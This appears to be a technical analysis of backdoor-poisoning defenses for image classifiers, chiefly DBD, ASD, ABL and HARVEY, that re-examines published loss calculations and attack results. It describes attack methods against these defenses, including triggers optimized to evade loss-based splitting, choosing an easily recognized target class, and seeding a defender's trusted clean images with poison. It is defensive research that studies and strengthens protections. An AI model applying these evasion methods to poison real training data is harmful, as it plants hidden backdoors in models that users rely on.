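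## Sorting training samples by loss when the poisoned labels are correct

DBD's split keeps the labels of about half the images in an average CIFAR-10 class, but the share can vary widely between classes. In one published test, DBD deleted the labels of 99% of the label-consistent poisoned images, and in another it apparently deleted only about half. The counts behind these results suggest that the target class matters more than the choice of loss function.

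### Three losses computed from one probability

Let $p_k$ be the probability that the model gives class $k$, and $q_k$ the probability that the label gives it. Cross-entropy (CE) and reverse cross-entropy (RCE) use the same two distributions in opposite roles:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{CE}}=-\sum_k q_k\ln p_k,\qquad \ell_{\mathrm{RCE}}=-\sum_k p_k\ln q_k.$$

An ordinary training label is one-hot, which means that $q_k$ is 1 for the stated class $y$ and 0 for all others. CE then reduces to $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability of the stated class. In RCE, a small number $\varepsilon$ stands in for the zeros. Let $C=-\ln\varepsilon$, the constant written as $A$ in the earlier gradient calculation. The stated class contributes nothing, because $\ln 1=0$, and the probabilities of the other classes add up to $1-p$. Hence

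$$\ell_{\mathrm{RCE}}=C\sum_{k\neq y}p_k=C(1-p).$$

Symmetric cross-entropy (SCE), the loss that DBD uses for its sorting, is $0.1\,\ell_{\mathrm{CE}}+\ell_{\mathrm{RCE}}$. With $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$, the value in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, $C$ is about 11.51. Three images labeled "bird" would have these losses:

| Image | $p$ | CE | RCE | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird that the model recognizes easily | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
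| Bird that is hard to recognize | 0.30 | 1.20 | 8.06 | 8.18 |
| Ship relabeled "bird" | 0.05 | 3.00 | 10.94 | 11.24 |

### The same ranking under every loss

All three losses fall as $p$ rises, so for a given trained model, the 50% of images with the lowest loss are the same under each, apart from ties caused by rounding. Under DBD's fixed cut, the choice of loss can therefore affect the first split only by changing how the final layer trains in stage 2. In stage 3, MixMatch trains the network with its own loss, so replacing SCE with CE only for the re-sorting would not change the split.

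Huang and colleagues plotted CE and SCE for BadNets at 20% poisoning, with both scaled to run from 0 to 1, and saw a much wider gap between poisoned and benign images under SCE. Part of such a gap comes from the scaling, because CE has no upper limit and a single image with a tiny $p$ can push the other scaled values toward zero. If the lowest $p$ in the dataset were $10^{-5}$, the relabeled ship would appear at 0.26 on the CE scale and 0.95 on the RCE scale, with the same rank on both. The hard bird would appear at 0.10 under CE and 0.70 under RCE. RCE therefore widens the plotted gap between images with high $p$ and images with low $p$, whether or not their labels are correct.

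*Two Sides of the Same Coin* argues that RCE alone separates poison better than SCE, because the CE part blurs the distinction. It bases this on similar histograms and also reports that RCE improved DBD's isolation of poison and protected it from some further attacks. With a fixed 50% cut, RCE cannot achieve this by sorting the same model's images differently, so any real improvement must come from training the final layer with RCE or from ordinary variation between runs.

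The choice of loss does matter when the defender cuts at a fixed loss value. HARVEY, the defense proposed in that paper, deliberately trains a strongly backdoored model and treats images with a low loss as poison. It cuts at half the maximum RCE, which corresponds to $p=50\%$ whatever the value of $C$. For comparison, the CE and SCE versions both used a cut of 5.0, which corresponds to very different probabilities:

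| Loss for the split | $p$ at the cut | BA, BadNets | BA, Blended | BA, IAB | BA, WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CE | 0.7% | 89.85 | 87.82 | 88.44 | 84.07 |
| SCE | about 47% or 57% | 90.90 | 93.01 | 92.76 | 89.82 |
| RCE | 50% | 93.34 | 93.37 | 93.11 | 93.56 |

(The SCE row has two values because the paper gives $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$ but a cut of 4.6052, which is half of $C$ for $\varepsilon=10^{-4}$.)

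The CE version accepted an image as benign only if the backdoored model gave its label a probability below 0.7%. It therefore discarded many benign images, which explains most of the lost accuracy. A CE threshold of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, corresponds to $p=50\%$ and would have produced the same split as RCE. Setting it doesn't require knowing which images are poisoned. The SCE version used a threshold much closer to 50% and nearly matched RCE on Blended and IAB. It still lost 2.4 points on BadNets and 3.7 on WaNet, perhaps because small differences in the split grow over HARVEY's 20 rounds.

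### How the loss changes the final layer

The derivative of SCE with respect to the score of the stated class is

$$\frac{\partial \ell_{\mathrm{SCE}}}{\partial z_y}=-(1-p)(0.1+Cp),$$

whereas for CE it is $-(1-p)$. When $p$ is close to zero, the CE derivative has a size of about 1 and the SCE derivative about 0.1. At $p=0.30$ the SCE derivative is about 2.5. Training with SCE thus puts most of its effort into images about which the layer is undecided and largely ignores labels that it already considers very unlikely.

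In the earlier example, 5% of the ships carried the label "bird" and all ships had the same features. CE training gives every ship a 5% probability of "bird", while SCE training lowers it to about 0.05%. This does not change the loss ranking, because the relabeled ships already ranked below the others. But a real final layer uses the same weights for all images, so a false label on one ship also shifts the probabilities for images with different features. SCE limits these shifts, which can change the ranking.

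Huang and colleagues trained without any split in their frozen-extractor tests. Switching the final layer from CE to SCE lowered the ASR from 12.19% to 6.24% for Blended and from 9.48% to 7.08% for WaNet, but only from 5.87% to 5.43% for the label-consistent attack. This pattern would be expected if SCE mainly protects the layer from false labels, since the label-consistent attack has none.

With the full defense, the choice of loss made little difference. Huang and colleagues tested two alternatives to SCE, generalized cross-entropy and a combination of RCE with normalized cross-entropy. The normalized loss depends on the probabilities of the other classes as well as on $p$, so it can rank images differently even for the same trained model. Even so, the ASR stayed at or below 1.51% for all the mislabeled attacks.

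### Which cats lost their labels

In the label-consistent test, Huang and colleagues found only 13 of the 1,250 poisoned cat images in DBD's first trusted half. DBD had deleted the labels of the other 99%, although those labels were correct.

They also looked at the images labeled "cat" on their own and calculated the share of poison among the 375, 750, 1,500 and 2,250 with the highest loss. These shares imply the following counts:

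| Rank among the cats, highest loss first | Images | Poisoned | Share poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–375 | 375 | 163 | 43.5% |
| 376–750 | 375 | 115 | 30.7% |
| 751–1,500 | 750 | 239 | 31.9% |
| 1,501–2,250 | 750 | 215 | 28.7% |
| 2,251–5,000 | 2,750 | 518 | 18.8% |

The attacker had poisoned 25% of the class. The 2,250 cats with the highest loss included 732 poisoned images, while a random selection of 2,250 would include about 563. If the poison is spread evenly within each row, a randomly chosen poisoned cat has a higher loss than a randomly chosen clean one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Two detection methods did worse in the same test. The 2,250 cats that spectral signatures ranked as most suspicious included only about 310 poisoned images, and activation clustering, which groups images by their features, removed none.

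Such a weak ranking cannot single out 99% of the poison. The most likely explanation, inferred from these counts, is that DBD rejected nearly all the cats. It rejected 1,237 poisoned cats, of which 732 were among the 2,250 cats with the highest loss, so the other 505 ranked lower. Even if those 505 came next with no clean cats between them, DBD must have rejected at least 2,755 cats, and that would require the share of poison to jump from 28.7% to 100% and then fall almost to zero. If the share never rose above 28.7% again, DBD rejected at least 4,010 cats. If the remaining poison was evenly spread, it rejected about 4,930 and trusted only about 70, compared with 2,500 trusted images in an average class.

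The mislabeled attacks support this explanation. Huang and colleagues describe BadNets as altering images chosen at random from the whole dataset. A random 5% of CIFAR-10 includes about 250 cats, for which the attack's label "cat" is correct. If DBD had trusted half of all cats, its trusted half would have included about 125 of these. It contained only 8 poisoned images in total under BadNets and 6 under Blended. So at least 97% of the correctly labeled poisoned cats lost their labels, even though no adversarial perturbation had made them look like dogs or frogs. This argument fails if the researchers excluded cats when choosing images to poison.

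In the BadNets test, about 670 of the 2,250 highest-loss images labeled "cat" were clean images of real cats. Hundreds of relabeled images of ships, trucks and other classes had a lower loss than these cats, so the final layer apparently fit the "cat" label to some ships better than to some real cats.

As a simplified example, suppose a group of images with identical features is 40% cats and 60% dogs, all correctly labeled. CE training gives each cat's label a probability of 40%. SCE training gives it only about 1.7%, because the layer assigns almost all the probability to the majority class, dogs. The cats' loss is then almost as high as that of relabeled ships.

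Benign accuracy also fits this account. When Huang and colleagues tuned only the final layer on the trusted half, accuracy fell by 4.4 points in the label-consistent test and by 2.6 to 3.5 points in the mislabeled ones. A layer trained on almost no cat images would stop predicting "cat" for many test images, which can lower accuracy by up to ten points.

This removes much of the support for the appendix's claim that DBD succeeded because of the perturbation. The best evidence for that claim was that DBD removed nearly all the poisoned cats, but it would also have removed cats that were hard to recognize for other reasons. The perturbation may still have contributed, as the 43.5% share of poison among the highest losses suggests. It could also have made the whole class harder to recognize, since a quarter of the cat images were unusual inputs for the network. The counts may also contain errors,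 since an entry for activation clustering lists 5,000 remaining WaNet images, twice as many as the attacker had poisoned.

The counts describe only the split before stage 3. The final model had a benign accuracy of 91.45%, so it can't have misclassified every cat. Either a few labeled cats were enough for MixMatch to learn the class, or many cats regained their labels when DBD re-sorted the images after each epoch. In the latter case, some poisoned cats probably regained theirs too, but the ASR stayed low.

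### Airplanes as the target class

*Two Sides of the Same Coin* measured DBD's split with airplanes as the target class. Against the label-consistent attack, the split removed the labels from 50.46% of the poisoned images (its recall), about as many as a random division into halves would.

Combining this recall with the reported precision of 10.09% gives the doubtful total of 5,000 poisoned airplanes. If the attacker had poisoned half the class, as the paper states, the same recall would give a precision of 5.05%. DBD left labels on about 1,240 poisoned airplanes if the reported precision is wrong, or about 2,480 if the stated poisoning rate is wrong.

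The mislabeled attacks provide a separate check, because about 500 of their 5,000 poisoned images were correctly labeled airplanes. On the small WRN16-1 network, 452 poisoned images kept their labels under BadNets and 441 under Blended. If most of these were airplanes, DBD kept the labels of up to 90% of the airplanes with a trigger, compared with at most 3% of the corresponding cats in the test by Huang and colleagues. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* also reports that a few poisoned images from the target class, like these airplanes, keep a low loss and can make DBD learn the backdoor again.

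Airplanes are therefore probably an easy class for DBD and cats a hard one, although neither paper gives the number of trusted images for each class. If DBD normally trusts about 90% of airplanes but only about 50% of perturbed ones, this suggests that the perturbation raised their loss, but not enough to remove the poison from an easy class.

### Traffic signs and Tiny-ImageNet

The following table shows the recall of DBD's split in the same series of tests, in percent:

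| Dataset and network | BadNets | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN16-1 | 90.96 | 50.46 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 85.46 | 50.46 |
| GTSRB, WRN16-1 | 14.79 | 70.53 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 0.45 | 1.00 |

On GTSRB with ResNet-18, the defense removed the labels from all the label-consistent poisoned images. Its precision of 5.66% implies about 1,110 poisoned images. If these made up half of the target class, the class had about 2,220 images, more than twice the average of about 910. Belonging to a large class is therefore not enough to keep images in the trusted half.

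The result for BadNets on the same network makes it doubtful that the perturbation was responsible. The attacker again drew images from all classes, so about 220 of them should have been signs of the target class with a correct label and no perturbation. They all lost their labels too. Only about ten poisoned images in each of the Trojan and WaNet attacks kept their labels. DBD seems to have discarded the labels of the entire target class on this network, as it apparently did with cats.

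However, recall does not reliably predict whether the attack succeeds. On GTSRB with WRN16-1, 85% of the BadNets poisoned samples kept their labels, most of them false, yet the ASR was 0.00%. If the recall figure is for the first split, later re-sorting may have corrected that split. Otherwise, one of the two figures is probably wrong.

Overlapping losses, the explanation in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, cannot account for the near-zero recall on Tiny-ImageNet. Even with complete overlap, about half of the poisoned images would have lost their labels, giving a recall of about 50%. At most 4.11% did so under any of the six attacks, so poisoned images had much lower losses than most benign ones. This suggests that the extractor had learned the triggers in stage 1 and that the final layer could use them to predict the target class. The trigger would then have been the easiest feature to recognize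 in a dataset on which DBD's benign accuracy was only about 51%. The same may be true of IAB on CIFAR-10 with WRN16-1, where the recall was 21.94%.

### A separate cut for each class

DBD trusts the 25,000 samples with the lowest losses across all ten classes, so an attacker who can choose the target class would benefit from picking one that a self-supervised extractor recognizes easily. To find one, the attacker could train such an extractor on a public dataset with similar classes and check which classes have the lowest losses.

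Lowering the trusted share may not stop this attacker. Huang and colleagues found that with a share of only 30%, DBD kept benign accuracy relatively high and ASR almost zero, but their target class was "cat". At that share, 15,000 images keep their labels, and in the extreme case three easy classes could supply all of them. As the share falls, the poisoned images of an easy class would be among the last to lose their labels.

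The defender could instead rank each class separately and trust the half of each with the lowest loss. This would remove the advantage of an easy target class. If DBD normally trusts up to 90% of airplanes, ranking by class would reduce this to 50%, and the attacker would lose much of the poison. It would also prevent the defender from starting stage 3 with hardly any labeled cats.

For a hard target class, a separate cut would weaken the defense. In the label-consistent test, judging by the counts above, the better half of the cats contained roughly 450 to 470 poisoned images instead of 13. Without a defense, 300 were enough for an ASR of 92.20%. The images that passed would be the ones the model recognizes best, so the network would learn less about the trigger from each. There is no published test of whether 450 of them would create a backdoor in stage 3.

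No threshold can make up for a ranking that barely separates poisoned from clean images of the same class. DBD removed the labels of 1,237 poisoned images and about 23,760 clean ones. Removing a fixed share of labels also fails to account for how much of the data is poisoned. Later defenses such as ASD let the split change during training.

### Treating a low loss as suspicious

Some defenses rely on the opposite assumption to DBD's, that poisoned images have unusually low losses. This can be true after ordinary training with labels, because the network may learn the trigger faster than it learns to recognize objects. ABL, a defense from 2021, trains the model briefly, isolates the images with the lowest loss and later makes the model unlearn them.

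Yang and colleagues tested ABL against their checkerboard attack, and ABL failed both to remove the backdoor and to preserve accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the poisoned images had losses similar to those of clean images or even higher, and the same trend appeared on 100 classes of ImageNet. The checkerboard therefore did not produce the low losses that ABL relies on. It is uncertain whether the higher losses would be high enough for DBD, because ABL's network learns from labels from the beginning, while DBD's final layer uses features learned without them.

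HARVEY also looks for low losses, and sorting in this direction tends to pick out whole classes as well. Its backdoored model predicts the target class so readily that most clean images of that class end up in the suspect set. Discarding the whole set would lower benign accuracy, so HARVEY recovers the clean images using an earlier version of the model that still recognizes ordinary objects. It also adds images from other classes to the backdoored model's training set, so that each class has at least 1% of its original number of images.

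*CSC* (Shi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) criticizes defenses that restrain poison during training for failing to detect certain attack variants, but this criticism is general and isn't specific evidence against DBD's 50% cut. *CSC* looks for isolated clusters of features instead of ranking images by loss. It does this in the early epochs of ordinary training, when it finds that triggers dominate the features of poisoned images. Such a cluster could reveal correctly labeled poison even in a class whose images all have similar losses, provided the trigger is strong enough to separate the poisoned images from the rest of the class.

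## Attacks designed to defeat loss-based splitting

The attackers in most of the tests so far ignored the defense. An adaptive attack takes the defense into account, and against loss-based splitting it is designed to make the defender keep the labels of the poisoned images. Researchers who propose a defense usually test one or two adaptive attacks themselves and report that they fail. In one of these tests, a trigger designed to defeat ASD, a defense newer than DBD, failed against ASD but reached an ASR of 99.9% against DBD.

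### Keeping the poisoned images in one cluster

In their adaptive test, Huang and colleagues gave the attacker the entire benign dataset and knowledge of the defender's network structure. The attacker can therefore train an extractor $g$ in the same way as the defender does in stage 1. The attacker then looks for the trigger $t$ that minimizes

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{x}\big\|g(G(x;t))-\bar g'\big\|_2-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\big\|\bar g'-\bar g_k\big\|_2 .$$

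Here $G(x;t)$ is one of the $M$ poisoned images, $\bar g'$ is their average feature vector, and $\bar g_k$ is the average for class $k$ of $K$. The first term pulls the poisoned images together, and the second pushes them as a group away from every class.

The formula contains neither labels nor a training loss, but forming a separate cluster would still help the poisoned images pass DBD's split. A ship relabeled "cat" would then have only neighbors labeled "cat", so the final layer could fit them easily.

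The trigger covered the whole CIFAR-10 image and did not have to be inconspicuous. The poisoned images were presumably mislabeled, since Huang and colleagues define a poisoned dataset as one in which altered images receive the target label. DBD reduced the attack success rate from 99.70% to 1.02% and benign accuracy from 94.96% to 93.21%. Huang and colleagues attribute the attack's failure to the retraining of the extractor.

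The undefended ASR shows that an ordinary network can learn the pattern, but not that the poisoned images formed a cluster in the defender's extractor, which was the purpose of the attack. If the pattern had replaced the images completely, they would have been identical and would have clustered in any extractor, with no conflicting labels nearby. An ASR of 1.02% would then be hard to explain. The pattern probably left much of the original images visible, and the optimization may never have produced a tight cluster. Huang and colleagues call such clustering very difficult in self-supervised learning.

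### How ASD splits the data

Gao, Bai and colleagues (2023) proposed ASD in *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*. ASD splits the data partly by how fast each image's loss falls. Like DBD, it trains with MixMatch on a labeled and an unlabeled pool of images. It starts with ten images per class that the defender knows are clean, instead of with DBD's long self-supervised stage.

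During the first 60 epochs on CIFAR-10, the defender adds ten images per class to the labeled pool every five epochs, choosing those with the lowest symmetric cross-entropy (SCE) in each class. At the end of this phase, the pool still holds less than 3% of the dataset. When Gao and colleagues enlarged it faster, many poisoned images got in and the defense could fail, especially against WaNet and the label-consistent attack.

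From epoch 60 to 90, the defender keeps the labels of the 50% of images with the lowest loss, whatever their class. Gao and colleagues prefer a common cut here because it lets in fewer poisoned images from the target class. (Their target class was "cat", which is probably a hard class for such a cut, as it was for DBD.)

The last phase, up to epoch 120, deals with clean images that are hard to recognize. They have high losses, as mislabeled poison does, so a loss filter would reject both. The defender copies the network, with parameters $\theta$, and trains the copy for one epoch on all the images with all their labels, which gives new parameters $\theta'$. For each image the defender computes the fall in loss,

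$$\Delta=\ell_{\mathrm{SCE}}(x,y;\theta)-\ell_{\mathrm{SCE}}(x,y;\theta'),$$

and moves the images with the smallest $\Delta$ into the labeled pool. The copy plays no further part in training. The idea is that a network learns a trigger within one epoch but needs much longer for an unusual cat.

Some invented but plausible probabilities show what this measure can and cannot separate. Here $p$ is again the probability that the model gives the stated label, and the target class is "bird":

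| Image labeled "bird" | $p$ before | $p$ after | Fall in SCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean bird, easy to recognize | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.2 |
| Clean bird, hard to recognize | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.2 |
| Ship with the trigger | 0.05 | 0.99 | 11.1 |
| Bird with the trigger, hard to recognize | 0.30 | 0.99 | 8.1 |
| Bird with the trigger, easy to recognize | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.5 |

A hard poisoned bird has the same loss as a hard clean one before the extra epoch, so DBD's filter could not distinguish them. ASD can, because only the poisoned bird's loss falls sharply during that epoch, even though its label is correct. The easy poisoned bird's loss starts at only 0.58 and cannot fall by more than that, so the bird enters the labeled pool along with the clean ones.

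Gao and colleagues also combined the two defenses. After ten epochs of DBD's stage 3 against BadNets, they replaced its loss filter with this measure. The stage then needed 25 epochs instead of 190, and benign accuracy was above 91% with an ASR below 4%.

### An attack on ASD that defeated DBD

To defeat this measure, the attacker needs the loss of poisoned images to fall about as little as that of clean images. Gao and colleagues assume an attacker who has the whole dataset and knows the victim's architecture, but cannot influence training. The attacker trains a clean surrogate model and optimizes a single pattern that covers the whole image and changes each pixel value by at most 32. The stated objective is to make the gradient of the loss small for poisoned images and large for clean ones. How much a training step lowers an image's loss depends on this gradient, so a small gradient should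 mean a small fall.

As written, the second half of the objective has no effect on the trigger. The clean images do not contain the trigger and the surrogate's weights are fixed, so changing the trigger cannot change the clean gradients. The attacker therefore only minimizes the gradient of the poisoned images.

The formula does not specify whether those images are labeled correctly. A smaller gradient generally means that the surrogate more readily classifies the image as a bird, whether it shows a bird labeled "bird" or a ship mislabeled "bird". In both cases the image's loss would be low before the extra epoch, so the attack is also suited to evading DBD's filter, although Gao and colleagues designed it for ASD.

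The attack reached an ASR of 99.8% without a defense and 1.4% under ASD. Gao and colleagues then varied the limit and included two other defenses, DBD and ABL, which isolates the images with the lowest loss early in training. The figures are ASRs in percent:

| Limit per pixel value | ABL | DBD | ASD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 99.7 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| 16 | 99.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 32 | 99.4 | 99.9 | 1.2 |

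The trigger may have been too faint to learn at a limit of 4, but the ABL result shows that a network can learn it at 8, so DBD did stop the attack at 8 and 16. DBD failed completely at 32, although benign accuracy was still 91.7%. Testing only the first three limits would have suggested that DBD resists this attack.

DBD's network probably learned the backdoor during training. The 99.9% could also come from a pattern that fools any model, with or without poisoned training data, but this is unlikely because the same kind of pattern fooled ASD's network in only 1.2% of cases. DBD's self-supervised extractor may have learned the pattern in stage 1, as it can with some other patterns that cover the whole image. Or the pattern may have moved the poisoned images toward the target class in feature space, which would lower their loss even if their labels were wrong. Counting the poisoned images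 that kept their labels and checking their positions in feature space would help distinguish these two explanations.

Gao and colleagues explain ASD's success by saying that the pattern transfers poorly from the surrogate to the defender's network. But the pattern clearly worked as a trigger on the undefended network and on DBD's, so it may be the small gradient that did not transfer. Without it, the pattern is an ordinary trigger that covers the whole image, and ASD held one such trigger, Blended, to an ASR of 1.6%. Gao and colleagues add that ASD keeps changing its two pools, so a match between poisoned and clean images at one point in training can disappear at another. The ASR stayed below 5% even when the attacker trained the surrogate with a semi-supervised loss, which is closer to what ASD does.

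### Making the model guess the target class

A second attack by Gao and colleagues is meant to work even though poisoned images may lose their labels, by making the model guess the target class for them so that MixMatch restores the label the defender removed. The attacker uses a trained surrogate to choose the trigger that brings the average features of the poisoned images as close as possible to those of the target class. The poisoned images are almost certainly mislabeled, because images from the target class would have similar features without any optimization. The ASR was 99.9% without a defense and 1.5% under ASD.

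This is a feature collision between two averages, so it too may fail when the defender trains a new network. Two groups of images can also have the same average even if no poisoned image is near the target class, so the objective may reach a low value without changing the guessed labels.

### Poison among the images the defender believes to be clean

ASD depends on its 100 starting images. When Gao and colleagues tested it with the trigger in some of these images, the ASR of the label-consistent attack was at most 2.5% with one to three poisoned images and 98.9% with four.

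A defender who has no certified clean data might draw ten images per class at random and check that each one matches its label. Mislabeled poison would rarely pass this check, but clean-label poison passes unless the person notices the trigger. If the attacker has poisoned a quarter of the target class, there is about a 22% chance that the ten images from that class include at least four poisoned ones. If the attacker has poisoned half the class, the chance is about 83%. The attacker needs no surrogate or optimization to get these odds, since they result from random drawing alone.

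A defender can avoid this risk by taking the starting images from another dataset. Gao and colleagues started from 100 ImageNet images and kept the label-consistent attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 at 2.8%.

### Correct labels without any optimization

The attacks on ASD are designed to give poisoned images a small fall in loss and a guessed label that matches the target class. Clean-label poison made from easily recognized images already has both properties, so clean-label attacks designed without knowledge of the defense might defeat a loss-based split.

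Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, provide figures for three of them. They used CIFAR-10 and a variant of ResNet-18, and poisoned half of the target class, "airplane". SIG and CTRL use patterns that cover the whole image. ASRs are in percent:

| Attack | No defense | DBD | ASD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIG | 93.9 | 97.5 | 99.5 |
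| CTRL | 95.9 | 57.8 | 89.3 |
| Label-consistent | 98.4 | 98.3 | 9.8 |

SIG was at least as successful with either defense as without one. CTRL lost some of its effect under DBD but little under ASD.

The ASD column fits the calculation above. SIG and CTRL leave the airplane recognizable, so the loss of the poisoned images starts low and can fall only a little. The label-consistent attack makes the airplane hard to recognize before adding the trigger, so its loss should drop sharply once the copy learns the trigger. Testing this explanation would require the losses themselves, which might also differ for other reasons.

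DBD's failure against the label-consistent attack agrees with *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, which also poisoned half of the airplanes. In the CIFAR-10 tests where DBD succeeded, at most a quarter of the cats were poisoned. This difference makes it more likely that the target class or the share of poisoned images explains much of the conflict between the results.

Xu and colleagues had an interest in showing that older defenses fail, and their version of DBD also failed against Blended, with a 100% attack success rate. But it held BadNets and WaNet to 2.6% each, so it was not generally broken. Under these conditions, an attacker using SIG does not seem to need an adaptive attack to defeat DBD or ASD.

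### Correctly labeled images as camouflage

*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie et al., 2023) uses correct labels for a different purpose. Its attacks contain mislabeled poison, but the attacker also puts the trigger on other images and leaves their labels correct. One ship with the trigger might be labeled "bird" and another "ship". The network can then no longer rely on the trigger alone, and the poisoned images are less likely to form a cluster the defender could detect.

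This approach makes sense against defenses that look for a separate cluster, but it could backfire against DBD. If the self-supervised extractor ignores the trigger, the ship labeled "bird" gets a high loss and DBD discards its label, while the ship labeled "ship" tends to keep its label. The network then learns from the remaining labels that the trigger does not change the class. The attacker would benefit only if the mislabeled images also passed the filter, or if many of the camouflage images came from the target class and so acted as clean-label poison.

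### Attacks on defenses that look for low losses

Several later defenses search for images that a network learns unusually fast. An attacker facing one of these defenses wants the poisoned images to have higher losses, whereas lower losses would help against DBD.

*Two Sides of the Same Coin* tests its defense, HARVEY, against an adaptive attacker who can alter the dataset but not the training. The attacker replaces some of the benign images with copies of a single picture of an airplane, which a network learns as quickly as a trigger, to try to make HARVEY remove the copies and leave the poison in place. This involves no optimization. The attacker adds the copies to each of six existing attacks, of which only the label-consistent one is clean-label.

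The ASR stayed at or below 2.57% for all six. For the label-consistent attack, it was 0.89% with airplanes as the target class and 0.74% with automobiles. The test did not measure ASR without the defense on the datasets with copies, so something other than the defense may have weakened the attacks. The copies lowered benign accuracy. Under the label-consistent attack, it fell from 93.52% without copies to 91.03% and 89.46%, partly because fewer different benign images remained. A defender could find exact copies with a simple search before training, so a more careful attacker would use very similar images instead.

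Xu and colleagues tested two adaptive attacks on their own defense, which uses CLIP, a public model trained to match images with text. The defense flags images whose labels have low probability under CLIP and images that the victim's model fits unusually well after a few epochs. The attacker knows how the defense works but does not control training.

The first attack is a clean-label variant of SIG, meant to raise the loss of the poisoned images in the victim's model. In one version, the attacker divides the wave pattern into 16 patches and hides a random half of them in each image. In another, the attacker reduces the pattern's opacity to 50%. The second attack, meant to confuse CLIP, mixes the features of two classes in one image and labels it as a third, so the poisoned images are mislabeled.

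| Attack | Poison | ASR, no defense (%) | ASR, CLIP-guided defense (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIG, random patches hidden | clean-label | 100.0 | 1.0 |
| SIG, reduced opacity | clean-label | 91.1 | 1.7 |
| SIG, both changes | clean-label | 95.9 | 2.4 |
| Mixed features, one source class | mislabeled | 85.0 | 0.3 |
| Mixed features, all source classes | mislabeled | 77.7 | 1.2 |

The SIG variants come closest to combining correct labels with an objective aimed at the split, but the attacker weakens the pattern by a fixed rule instead of optimizing it against the defense. Some poisoned images escaped detection, though the defense found all those with a strong trigger. Xu and colleagues consider the missed images harmless because they contain little of the trigger. This may not hold for every pattern, since a faint checkerboard in the training images was enough to create a backdoor that a stronger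 checkerboard activated at test time.

The attack with mixed features had little chance of success. Xu and colleagues explain that CLIP may confuse the two classes in the picture, but does not mistake the picture for the third class. CLIP therefore still assigns the false label a low probability, which the attack was supposed to raise. The low ASRs in the last two rows are little evidence of how an attack that did raise it would perform.

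Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, add a small side branch to the network. The branch is supposed to learn the trigger first, and the defender removes it after training. They point out that if the branch doesn't reliably learn a complex trigger in the early epochs, the main network may learn it instead. To prevent this, they add loss terms that push each part of the network away from the features the other part learned in the previous epoch. An adaptive attacker would look for a trigger that a small branch learns slowly but a large network still learns well. This is another reason results for fast-learned triggers such as small patches may not carry over.

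### Testing against the complete defense

Researchers ran most of these adaptive tests on their own defenses, and they had little reason to keep improving an attack that had failed. The attack that reached 99.9% against DBD came from a different group, who designed it to test their own defense and did not tune it to DBD. It still succeeded, although Huang and colleagues' own adaptive attack on DBD had failed.

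The optimized attacks on DBD and ASD also share a limitation. The attacker optimizes the trigger on a fully trained surrogate, and it might not stay effective through the defender's long training process, which involves new weights, random alterations and repeated sorting. A failed attack may therefore reflect weak optimization rather than a strong defense. A more informative test would check whether the poison has the intended property, such as a small fall in loss, on the defender's own network. If it does and the attack still fails, that is evidence for the defense. None of these attacks clearly uses correctly labeled poison optimized to pass a loss-based split, which is the case that matters most for clean-label attacks.

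An attacker could also skip the surrogate for the split and run the complete defense on several candidate triggers. Gao and colleagues measured about 12.7 hours for one run of DBD on CIFAR-10. At that speed, twenty candidates would take about eleven days on a single machine, which is feasible for an attacker with access to the dataset. The best candidate might do worse in the defender's run, which would start from different random weights, but the attacker could check for this by repeating the most promising runs.

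## Defenses that search for the trigger instead of a wrong label

Unlike DBD and ASD, defenses such as Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) and HARVEY treat a low loss early in ordinary training as a sign of poison. A trigger looks much the same in every poisoned image, while birds differ in pose, color and background. The network may therefore link the trigger to "bird" before it can recognize birds reliably. If it does, the poisoned images have a lower loss than clean ones, whether or not their labels are correct.

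### Anti-Backdoor Learning

For the first 20 epochs of ABL, the defender trains on all images with the loss

$$\ell_{\mathrm{LGA}}=\mathrm{sign}(\ell-\gamma)\,\ell,$$

where $\ell$ is the ordinary cross-entropy of an image and $\gamma$ is a threshold. Above the threshold, training lowers the loss as usual. Below it, the sign becomes negative and training pushes the loss back up. The aim is to hold clean images near $\gamma$ while images with an easily learned trigger still reach lower values. A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of about 61% for the stated label.

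The defender then isolates the 1% of images with the lowest loss (500 images on CIFAR-10) and continues training on the rest. In the last five epochs, the defender raises the network's loss on the isolated images to make the network unlearn them. ABL does not need to find every poisoned image. If the attacker altered 2,500 images, at least 2,000 stay in the training set, but unlearning the isolated ones should still break the link between the trigger and the target class.

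Correct labels make this last step riskier. When the network unlearns a ship labeled "bird", it can raise its loss by predicting "ship", which is correct. With a correctly labeled bird, it can raise its loss by ignoring the trigger, but also by getting worse at recognizing birds.

### HARVEY's four stages

HARVEY, from *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, uses its backdoored model only to find the poisoned samples and then trains a new network without them.

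In stage 1, the defender trains a model normally for 20 epochs and takes the half of the dataset with the lowest reverse cross-entropy loss as the first set of suspects. If the attacker poisoned 5% of the dataset and all the poisoned samples fall in that half, they make up 10% of the suspects.

In stage 2, the defender discards that model and trains a reference model over 20 rounds. Each round has 10 epochs on the suspects, using ABL's loss with $\gamma=0.01$, and one epoch that raises the loss on presumably clean images that the model classifies correctly. The reference model gets better at detecting the trigger and worse at recognizing objects. The defender then uses it to sort the whole dataset again. The next round starts from the half of the new suspects with the lowest loss. In a test with the Blended trigger, the sorting stabilized after about 10 rounds.

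In stage 3, the defender uses the reference model from the first round to recover clean images of the target class from the suspects. In stage 4, the defender trains a new network for 100 epochs on the images that HARVEY classifies as clean and discards the others. The whole process takes about an hour on CIFAR-10.

### D-ST and CBD

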